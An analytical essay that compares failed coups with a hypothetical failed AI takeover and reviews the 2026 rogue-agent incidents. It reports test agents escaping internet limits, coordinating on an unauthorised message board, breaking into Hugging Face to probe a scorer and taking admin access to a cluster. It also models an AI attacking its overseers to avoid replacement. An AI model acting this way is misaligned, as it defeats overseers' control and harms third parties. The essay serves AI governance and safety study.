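Pérez survived both coup attempts and lost office by legal means. In May 1993 the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to try him for misusing a secret government fund, and the Senate suspended him. That December the two main parties' candidates won only 46% of the vote between them, and turnout fell from 82% to 60%. Rafael Caldera, who had founded Copei but ran against it, won the election. After the first coup attempt he had told Congress that hungry people could not be expected to defend democracy. He released Chávez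 in 1994.

Chávez won the presidency on 6 December 1998 with 56.2% of the vote. A year later Venezuelans approved a new constitution, which ended the republic he had attacked in 1992.

Much of the evidence suggests that this election result had causes other than the coup. The riots of 1989 came three years before the coup. Pérez lost his office over charges that he misused public funds, although his party might have defended him harder if officers had not twice tried to overthrow him. Chávez was also far behind in the polls at the start of 1998, six years after his broadcast. If the coup had made him an obvious choice for president, he should have been popular sooner. He gained ground that year as oil prices collapsed and other candidates faded. The coup mainly helps explain why he, and not some other critic of the two parties, was in a position to benefit.

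### The cases compared

| Case | Did the attackers come from the coercive institutions? | Who defeated them? | Who was ready to gain? | How long did the order last, and who ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, September 1917 | Yes, the commander-in-chief | Railway workers, garrison soldiers and armed workers | The Bolsheviks, through the soviets | Eight weeks; the Bolsheviks overthrew the government by force |
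| Algiers, April 1961 | Yes, retired generals with serving units | De Gaulle, with conscripts and commanders who stayed loyal | The FLN, which had its own provisional government | Fourteen months; France and the FLN negotiated an end to French rule |
| Greece, December 1967 | Partly, the king with loyal generals | Officers loyal to the junta | The junta, which was already in power | Five and a half years; the junta abolished the monarchy, and voters confirmed this in 1974 |
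| Venezuela, February and November 1992 | Yes, mostly middle-ranking officers | Loyal troops | At first Caldera, and later Chávez himself | Fifteen months for the president and nearly eight years for the constitution; a court and the Senate removed him, and voters replaced the constitution |
| Soviet Union, August 1991 | Yes, the heads of the army, the KGB and the police | Crowds, and officers who would not attack them | Yeltsin and the other republic leaders | Four months; the republic leaders dissolved the Union |

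The political order fell fastest where a rival already ran institutions that people obeyed. In 1917 and 1991 the rival was in the same city as the government and had its own elected body and supporters among the soldiers. Chávez had neither public office nor a party in 1992, and he took almost seven years to win the presidency.

How the attackers lost also seems to matter. The political order took longest to fall in Greece and Venezuela, where loyal troops beat the rebels. This roughly fits the idea that a regime looks stronger when it repels outsiders and weaker when its own units refuse orders. Algeria is in between, because many soldiers ignored the generals but obeyed de Gaulle, who could then use the army to carry out a withdrawal that its former commanders hated.

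### How these cases were chosen

This section includes these four cases because a political order ended after each of them, so they cannot show how often failed seizures of power are followed by such an ending. Many failed coups do not end the political order. In February 1981, armed civil guards occupied Spain's parliament, but King Juan Carlos told the army's commanders to stay loyal, and the young democracy survived. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government survived a coup attempt in July 2016, then dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and won a referendum that greatly increased the president's powers.

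The coup data that Baker and colleagues used contain 463 country-years with a failed coup since 1950. To find out how often a failed coup is followed by the end of a political order, a researcher would have to check all of them, after deciding what counts as the end of an order and how soon it must come. Both choices affect the answer. Algeria counts only if the order is French rule in Algeria, since the French Republic itself grew stronger. Venezuela counts only if the window is at least seven years, but over a few decades many orders end even if nobody attacks them.

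Even if we knew how often political orders collapse after failed coups, that frequency would not show that the coups caused the collapses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 shaky states each survive a coup and 10 of them lose their political order within two years. If 10 of 100 equally shaky states without a coup also lost theirs, the comparison would give no evidence that the coups made a difference. Plotters tend to act when a state is already in trouble, so a fair comparison would need states in similar trouble where nobody tried to seize power. Such states are hard to identify, because a weak state that has not yet had a crisis may look strong.

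### What the cases share with August 1991

In all four cases, people were already challenging a weakened order before the attack, as the republics were in the Soviet Union. Russia's government had lost an offensive and faced an armed rising in July. French voters had accepted Algerian self-determination, Greeks had abolished their monarchy once already, and Venezuelans had rioted against their government.

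Most of the attackers, like the Emergency Committee, were trying to save something that their failure helped to destroy. The generals in Algiers lost French Algeria, Constantine lost his throne, and Kornilov brought the Bolsheviks closer to power. Chávez, the exception, wanted to end the existing republic and eventually did. The Soviet plotters had no comparable success, partly because they had no popular cause to run on in an election.

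The closest parallel to Gorbachev is Kerensky. Each man survived because a rival resisted the attack, and the rival then had a better claim to have defended the country. Yeltsin used this claim to take over Soviet institutions by decree, with Gorbachev's reluctant approval. The Bolsheviks used the soviets and the armed workers to overthrow Kerensky, and several years of civil war followed.

The Soviet Union differed most from the other cases in having republics with their own parliaments, borders and governments, which allowed their leaders to use Moscow's weakness to gain independence within days. Finland and Ukraine were seeking autonomy from Russia in 1917, and both declared independence within months of the Bolshevik takeover, but no constitution recognised their right to leave, as the Soviet constitution did for its republics. The Soviet Union was also at peace when its republics broke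 away, whereas Russia in 1917 and France in 1961 were fighting wars that much of the public no longer wanted.

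## How a failed AI takeover could weaken institutions

The Emergency Committee needed thousands of people to carry out its orders, and it failed because enough of them refused. AI systems that tried to take power might need far fewer human followers, so the lessons of 1991 apply to them only in part.

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain lasting control over human institutions against human wishes. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes it as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems". A failed AI takeover is an attempt that people notice and stop. No known incident clearly fits this definition, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

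A rogue-agent incident occurs when an AI agent acts on real systems without authorization. It counts as a takeover attempt only if the agent is trying to gain lasting control. In an AI-enabled coup, people use AI systems to seize power for themselves.

"Loss of control" is a broader term than "takeover". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. In a failed takeover, people keep or regain control, though they may suffer heavy losses in doing so.

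A passage reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Sudden loss of control* compares an AI takeover to the 1973 coup in Chile, where the army overthrew an elected president and then ruled for 17 years. That coup succeeded, so it offers little guidance about failure. The parallels with 1991 that follow are inferences unless a named source supports them.

### Why an AI system might act too early

An AI system seeking lasting control might try to seize it before it was sure to win, because waiting is also risky. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that developers keep retraining and replacing their models, so a system that waits could have its goal changed or be replaced itself. The first attempt might therefore come from a fairly weak system that people could defeat.

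*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this pressure. At each time step, the system earns a reward r, and people shut it down with a fixed probability p. A reward one step later is worth γ (gamma) times as much as a reward now. If the system never confronts its overseers, its expected reward adds up to r / (1 − γ(1 − p)). It can instead give up C in reward to confront them and try to secure permanent control.

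Suppose r is 1, γ is 0.99 and C is 5, all invented numbers. Permanent control is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100. Confrontation is worth 100s − 5 if it succeeds with probability s and otherwise leaves the system with nothing.

| Chance of shutdown at each step | Value of not confronting | Chance of success needed to confront |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 55% |
| 10% | 9 | 14% |

A system that expects people to replace it soon will accept much worse odds. In the 10% row, a system with a 60% chance of success attacks and usually wins. If institutions improve their defences and cut that chance to 20%, it still attacks but fails four times in five. It holds back only when the chance drops below 14%.

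Moderately good defences can therefore cause attempts to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, while very good defences prevent attempts altogether. Gruetzemacher similarly thinks that credible defences deter attempts. But he thinks AI systems that know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks once defences have closed the easiest routes to power.

Expected improvements in defence could also provoke an attack. An AI system with a 20% chance of succeeding this year and a 5% chance next year has a reason to act now, much as the Soviet plotters had a reason to act before the treaty signing scheduled for 20 August.

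Errors of judgement make early failures even more likely. Suppose ten different systems each have an actual chance of success of only 5%, and each has a 10% chance of overestimating its prospects badly enough to attack. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Ten copies of one model would probably make the same mistake, so they would behave more like a single system.

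Readers of *Can the AI afford to wait?* replied that a system weaker than the rest of the world combined would have better options than a doomed attack, such as trading with people, seeking legal rights or arguing openly for its aims. This is a good objection, but a system that revealed its aims would still have to trust people not to shut it down. The republics had the same commitment problem with Moscow. Another reader doubted that AI systems have fixed goals that they would try to protect from retraining. Systems without such goals would have less reason to hurry.

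*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would not make clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down at the last second. If this is right, only weaker systems would attempt a takeover and fail, and people could not assume that whatever stopped them would stop a stronger one.

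### What people would learn from the failure

The Soviet state looked weaker after August 1991 because of how the plotters failed, and the way an AI takeover attempt failed would matter too. If a planned safeguard stopped the attempt, people would have some reason to trust the institutions that built the safeguard, but if someone discovered the attempt by chance, people would have reason to fear the next one.

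Suppose one government's safeguards stop 95% of takeover attempts, while another government has only a 50% chance of surviving each one, by luck. After one failed attempt, the two look the same to outsiders. Over five attempts, the first government would stop all five about 77% of the time and the second would survive all five about 3% of the time. Outsiders therefore also need to know why the attempt failed.

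One planned safeguard is a rule that several people must approve any critical action. If an AI system had a 30% chance of persuading each of three officials, and each decided independently, it would persuade all three less than 3% of the time. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* supports such rules. It also warns that a programme of repeated security reviews could take years, which would be too slow if AI capabilities rose suddenly.

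The public would have less direct evidence of a failed AI takeover than it had of the 1991 coup. Muscovites could see the tanks stop, and viewers elsewhere saw Yeltsin on one of them. The evidence of an AI system's conduct would be in computer logs, many held by the company that built it. The public would have to rely on investigators, and the company would have a stake in their findings.

Investigators might also be unable to explain the system's behaviour. *Will there be warning shots?* contrasts AI with aviation and spaceflight, where engineers understand each component well enough to trace a failure to its probable cause. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. A government could then announce the end of the attack without being able to explain why it had started.

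The third difference is that suspicion could spread much faster through AI systems than it did through the Soviet army. Yazov's part in the coup was weak evidence about any particular colonel's loyalty. But if one copy of an AI model attacks its owners, every other copy becomes suspect, including well-behaved copies in hospitals and banks.

People would also need to know who was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran four times. Participants played members of a US National Security Council committee after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or somebody else. Many thought the United States could not respond adequately with its current capabilities. An exercise shows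 only what participants thought they would do, but this one suggests a government could act harshly against the wrong culprit.

Even a planned safeguard that worked could do some harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that apparent success in making advanced AI safe could make governments, companies and the public complacent.

### When the attackers also run the offices

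Gorbachev replaced the head of the KGB within a day, and most of its officers stayed at work. A government that had handed much of its work to AI systems could not keep them working in the same way if they had attacked it. It would have to switch them off, and would lose some of its ability to write software, monitor its networks and pay benefits.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, predicts significant automation even in the most important institutions, partly because militaries and AI companies face competition. The main risk it describes is that AI staff could obey one leader completely, whereas soldiers and civil servants can refuse. The refusals of August 1991 show how much this check can matter. A state that replaces its staff with AI systems loses people who might refuse an illegal order and who could do the work if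 the AI systems became the threat.

Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, mainly to prevent human plotters from controlling all of it. Having several providers would also limit the damage from a failed AI takeover, because a government could switch off one provider's systems and keep the others running. This would help less if officials could not tell whether the other systems were safe and switched them off too.

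Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much harm they would do. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre. Class 1 measures restrict networks or computing more widely, and Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power, which could affect billions of people. He argues that governments should use a measure only when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the measure would do. In a society that runs on AI, measures to stop an attack would do more damage, so leaders following this rule might hesitate for longer.

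He also argues that governments must remove the threat before they restore normal service, or they will face the same threat again. The state could therefore go without the systems for much longer than the attack lasted, while voters and businesses demand them back.

Recovery could still be quicker than it would have been for the Soviet central government. Training a new generation of officers takes years, but technicians might reinstall an older AI model in days if they trusted it. Much would depend on how many people could still do the work without AI.

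### Who would take charge

In 1991 authority went to Yeltsin, who had visibly resisted the coup, and not to Gorbachev, who had survived it. After a failed AI takeover, several kinds of organisation could make a similar claim:

- A ministry or security service could gain powers over other departments' computers because it had ordered the shutdown.
- The army could take over essential services if civilian offices could not run without their AI systems.
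- The company that built the systems could become indispensable because only its staff could inspect them and say when it was safe to restart.
- A foreign state could gain influence if the systems ran in its data centres, or if its agencies had discovered the attack.

The risk is greater where nobody has agreed in advance who makes decisions in an emergency. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who would declare an AI incident an international emergency and who would speak to the public. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, so whoever acted first would in effect set them.

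China may have a smaller gap in emergency preparedness. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), it has had a unified emergency system with defined responsibilities since the early 2000s. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. A failed takeover there would probably strengthen bodies that already answer to the central leadership.

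The comparison with Yeltsin has limits because he had won a presidential election two months before the coup, whereas an AI company has no electoral mandate and the public might blame it for building the attacker. A government that handled the crisis well could also become stronger, as de Gaulle's did after the generals' putsch in Algiers.

Emergency powers could outlast the emergency, as the powers Yeltsin claimed during the coup did. Gruetzemacher considers a recovery inadequate if it restores infrastructure but concentrates power.

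However, governments would be tempted to concentrate AI development after a failed AI takeover. Forethought advises them to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and supporters of such a project would have a strong argument that the failed takeover had shown the need. The project could give a few officials exclusive access to the most capable systems, which Forethought identifies as one of the three main risk factors for an AI-enabled coup, so a failed takeover by AI systems could make it easier for people to seize power later.

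### Leaving shared systems and agreements

The Soviet republics left a state whose promises they no longer trusted, and each departure gave the others more reason to leave. After a failed AI takeover, firms and governments that share AI systems, data platforms or safety agreements could face the same choice.

An agreement between states to limit dangerous AI would be especially vulnerable to a failed takeover. If a member sincerely promised to control its AI systems and one of those systems then nearly took over a ministry, the other members would know that member might be unable to keep its promise. Fear of Moscow's bad faith was enough to turn Kravchuk against a new union treaty, and doubts about a member's competence could have the same effect on an AI agreement.

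But leaving an AI supplier might be harder than leaving the Soviet Union was in 1991. Each republic already had a parliament, a government and borders, while a firm would need to find another supplier, and Forethought notes that only a few organisations develop the most advanced AI. The firm might stay with a supplier it distrusted, or move to a rival whose systems had the same weaknesses.

A shared danger could also hold an agreement together. In 1991 the republics could escape the centre by becoming independent, but no state can be sure of escaping an AI system that spreads through global networks. Gruetzemacher says that no country could manage such a major incident without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty. This makes leaving AI agreements less attractive, and more damaging if it happens.

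### A hypothetical case

In this hypothetical case, a country uses one foreign company's AI systems to write government software, monitor its networks and process benefit claims. It also shares a data platform with four neighbours. A monitoring system that the government plans to replace tries to gain permanent control of the state's computer accounts. A clerk checking an unrelated bill notices something odd, and the interior minister disconnects the system that night.

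1. **Revelation:** Investigators report that no alarm went off. Voters conclude that only the clerk's luck saved them.
2. **Compromised institutions:** The government switches off all the company's systems, because they are copies of the same model. The benefits office used to process 100,000 claims a week, 80,000 of them by AI. It can now process 20,000, and after six weeks it has a backlog of 480,000.
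3. **Transfer of authority:** Parliament gives the interior minister control of every ministry's computers. Only the company can say when the systems are safe, so it also gains a say in when the benefits office reopens fully.
4. **Exit:** Two neighbours leave the shared platform, which costs 100 million a year to run. Each remaining member's share rises from 20 million to 33 million, and a third neighbour leaves too.

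Suppose that an automatic alarm had caught the same attempt, a second company's systems handled half of the AI claims, and the law gave the minister emergency powers for only 30 days. The backlog after six weeks would be 240,000, the ministries would get their computers back, and the neighbours would have seen the alarm work. The government would still have a serious problem, but the later steps would be much less likely.

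Even after a lucky escape, the full sequence is far from certain. If each of the last three steps had an even chance of following from the one before, all three would happen in one case in eight. The outcome would also be milder than in 1991, because the neighbours were already independent and the country would still exist.

### Warning shot, weakening or shrug

Many people who worry about AI expect a failed AI takeover to do some good. They call such an event a warning shot, meaning something harmful or alarming, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that governments are bad at regulating abstract future dangers but respond to failures they have seen. One clear incident could make pauses, limits on deployment and mandatory oversight politically possible. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly suggests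 that governments may need an emergency before they consider halting dangerous AI work.

Organizations have learned from disasters before. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers worked out the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. But *Will there be warning shots?* argues that NASA learned from the fire because it was already close to a working rocket and understood its machine.

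The same page makes the strongest argument that people would dismiss a failed attempt. It calls the response to AI models that had lied to their developers or tried to escape in tests a "collective shrug". Each case looked minor, and developers had an incentive to play it down. The page also notes that research on making viruses more dangerous continued largely unchecked after COVID-19, even though nobody could rule out a laboratory leak. It dates from August 2025, before incidents such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader of *Preparing for a warning shot* has since called that attack the kind of event the essay anticipated.

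People might also react strongly but aim at the wrong target. *Will there be warning shots?* compares this with the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the terrorists who organised the attacks were based mainly in Afghanistan. It suggests that if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they should build more capable defensive AI even faster.

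| View | What people would conclude | What would follow within a year or so | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | AI systems are dangerous, and institutions can control them if they act | Tested shutdown plans, independent inspection and limits on the riskiest systems | New rules that nobody enforces |
| Weakening | The institutions that should control AI cannot do so | Long service failures, lasting emergency powers, and states or firms leaving shared systems | Services return, and emergency powers end on time |
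| Dismissal | The attempt was a fault in one product | The same systems back in use with small changes | Lasting changes to law or budgets |

A failed AI takeover could both serve as a warning shot and weaken institutions. For example, a government could pass strict AI laws but depend more than ever on the company that enforces them.

Most institutions would probably survive a single failed attempt, as many states have survived failed coups with their political order intact. Serious weakening seems likely only if the attempt failed by chance, the state relied on one supplier's systems for much of its work, and another organisation was ready to take the institutions' place. A government can test its dependence on a supplier in advance by switching off that supplier's systems for a day and recording which services stop.

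## What the rogue AI agent incidents of 2026 did to authority and trust

Several AI incidents of 2026 involved rogue agents, and they give some evidence of how companies, governments and the public respond to such agents. Nobody has shown that any AI incident that year was a takeover attempt. After the August coup, authority moved to Yeltsin, people stopped trusting the central government's promises, and the republics left the union. The incidents of 2026 were far smaller, but they could have had any of these effects in a milder form.

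### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skills, and OpenAI had meant them to work separately and without internet access.

Two accounts appeared on 26 August. One was the company's own, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other was by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates what advanced AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The main dates, mostly from OpenAI's account, are these:

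- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents.
- **Late May:** Agents reach the internet without permission, and one OpenAI team notices.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails, and then rebuilds the service.
- **8 July:** Agents in the new evaluation set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.
- **10–13 July:** Agents attack Hugging Face.
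- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- **19 July:** A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to start stopping the evaluation.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the attack.
- **21 July:** OpenAI says publicly that it was involved.

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, some after recognising that it lay outside their task. Officers with doubts had stalled in 1991, but agents with doubts often took part anyway.

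The alert of 19 July came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access, on 26 May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI says the people who handled the July failure did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison cites a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. According to that talk, the company learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

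It is also unclear how much anyone's defences helped end the attack. It wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended at once. OpenAI's alert, a planned safeguard, did stop a later phase in which agents had moved on to OpenAI's own networks, but only after the damage to Hugging Face was done.

### What the agents were trying to do

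Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' work, and less by stealing the answers. Many of the agents had faulty tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they were looking for another way to pass. They believed the scorer would check their method as well as their answer, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the effort gained them nothing.

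OpenAI gives a slightly different explanation, citing agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a main driver. It found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 (out of 898) that none of its models had ever solved. In both accounts the agents were cheating on a test, and neither investigation concluded that they sought lasting control.

Wijk and colleagues' finding on motive is good evidence about the attack on Hugging Face, but it is of little use for understanding the week that followed, because the period OpenAI set for the outside investigators ended on 13 July. Between then and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. This part of the incident looks most like a bid for control, and the main source for it is OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its findings. The finding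 on motive is also limited because Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long records.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Other companies had incidents too. In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), security-firm executive Parnes counts about 30 disclosed cases at four AI developers. One affected a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the country learned of the breach 84 days later. Parnes's firm sells security, so he has an interest in making the danger look large, but the delay can be checked against dates.

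Of the cases described here, the Medicare incident is the closest to an attack on a state institution. Australian patients cannot replace Medicare the way developers can switch suppliers after a breach at Hugging Face. The Australian government did not know about the incident for 84 days, so it could not warn anyone during that time.

### Who gained authority

The companies made the most disruptive changes themselves. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs and isolated its tests more strictly. In late September, it paused more of its work after another agent bypassed internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our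 alignment and security efforts* (2026). Each company decides for itself when to pause and resume work.

Outside evaluators from METR gained access to OpenAI but could only make requests, whereas Yeltsin could make Gorbachev read out evidence against his own ministers. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, took no payment, and accepted about $400,000 in credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They thought it had been forthcoming and said they had marked every omission important to their conclusions. They also admitted that some of their judgement calls in drafting reflected a worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators again.

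Two official inquiries had more force because the FTC and the Senate could compel companies to hand over evidence, a power both had before the incidents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI developers, and Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI earlier that month. The FTC's inquiry may not be a response to the attack, since Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part.

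On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the two sides did not set dates until 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim to" meet by the January date.

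The most detailed official response was *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a technical document published on 16 October by NIST, which sets technical standards, the NSA, an intelligence agency, and CISA, which is responsible for civilian cybersecurity. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general.) It gives ten practices for preventing and handling incidents, and defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits. The Hugging Face attack meets this definition and an unauthorised payment would too, but an incident in which an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving does not.

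*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls this the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing such tests and notes that it is voluntary. Companies must still obey existing laws on reporting cyberattacks, but according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they may choose whether to tell the agencies about an AI system's own misconduct or a near miss.

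The creation of a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, came closest to a transfer of authority. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman would lead it. By the middle of the month it had begun work under a 120-day timetable and was telling AI developers to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

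Four weeks later it had changed its approach. At a meeting on 12 November, officials urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, hoping that companies would then report more. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News reported this in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report that relied on an unnamed official. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* confirms only that the members discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy firms, could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

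The case for this change is that a government that depends on companies for information should not punish them for providing it. But companies had disclosed agents' break-outs weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, which suggests that voluntary disclosure does not work and supports the opposite policy. In November, IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* noted that the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting.

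| Response in 2026 | Could anyone compel an AI company through it? |
|---|---|
| Company pauses, from July | No; each company could resume when it liked |
| METR and Redwood's investigation, July and August | No; OpenAI invited them and set the scope |
| Senate inquiry, September | Yes, to give evidence, under powers the Senate already had |
| FTC inquiry, confirmed 30 September | Yes, under existing law |
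| White House accord, 29 September | No |
| Joint agency guidance, 16 October | No, apart from reporting duties that already applied |
| Task force's liability proposal, 12 November | No; it would ease the pressure on companies |

By early December, none of these measures had given anyone new binding power over AI companies. That could change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress, but many issues besides AI influenced the elections.

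### What the polls show about trust

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University national poll of American adults released on 30 September, found that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% had "not so much", and 24% had some or a lot. Without an earlier result for the same question, the poll cannot show whether trust fell after July.

Quinnipiac did have an earlier result for another question, whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% expected more harm, "little changed" from March. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, random error could produce a difference of about four points, so the polls might have missed a small shift but should have detected a large one. But the question is a poor test of attitudes to rogue agents, because someone who worries about a hacked company might still find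 AI useful for writing letters.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) points the other way. In its 18–21 September survey for *The Economist*, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks from AI very serious. YouGov and Quinnipiac could both be right if people came to see AI as more dangerous in general without expecting more harm to themselves.

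In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of respondents said AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Ipsos questioned members of a standing panel. More of them saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) than of widespread job losses (65%).

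The polls also suggest who Americans want to take charge of AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% agreed that companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on 8 October that about eight in ten US adults in an Associated Press-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. But 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

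In August 1991, Russians who had lost faith in Gorbachev could turn to a president they had elected two months before. Americans in 2026 wanted somebody to supervise AI companies but had no obvious candidate, which may be one reason why so much distrust led to so little change in who held power.

### Whether anyone left

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 1.2 billion weekly users by late September, about two months after the company admitted its part in the attack. If users were leaving as the republics left the Soviet Union, too few left to show in that total.

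The number of weekly users would still have risen if 12 million people had given up ChatGPT in protest while 50 million others joined. People can also keep using a product whose makers they distrust. OpenAI said that the attack had not affected its customers' data, so most users had no direct reason to leave. Businesses and governments that give AI agents access to their own systems might have had one, but a count of weekly users provides very little information about them.

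The White House accord is slightly more comparable to the New Union Treaty, since its members could leave. None of the six companies had done so by 3 December, and the task force's chairman had suggested that others might join. But the accord had required little of them so far, as the first deadline was four weeks away. The republics' disagreements became serious only when they had to decide what they would give up.

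### Other causes and a much smaller shock

Other developments in the same months could each have moved the polls, or pushed the White House towards an accord, without an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards partly because of the capabilities of Astra, its next model, and the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace. People were also worried about jobs, and candidates in the November elections argued over data centres. Still, the incidents probably sped up the official response, since the October guidance deals with exactly this kind of event. OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" may also have helped. One of the outside investigators shares that view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

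The small size of the shock explains the lack of upheaval much better than the time elapsed does. A little over four months passed between OpenAI's admission and the December meeting at the White House, about as long as the Soviet Union lasted after the coup failed. That failure discredited the leaders of the army, the KGB and the police at once, whereas the agents in July ran nothing the public depended on. No ministry had to shut down its systems and no official had to resign.

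Because the shock was so small, the calm that followed is weak evidence of how institutions would cope with a real takeover attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that American institutions are too fragile to survive one intact, and that an incident the size of July's would visibly damage fragile institutions 10% of the time and sturdy ones 2% of the time. Seeing no damage then lowers the chance that they are fragile from 50% to about 48%.
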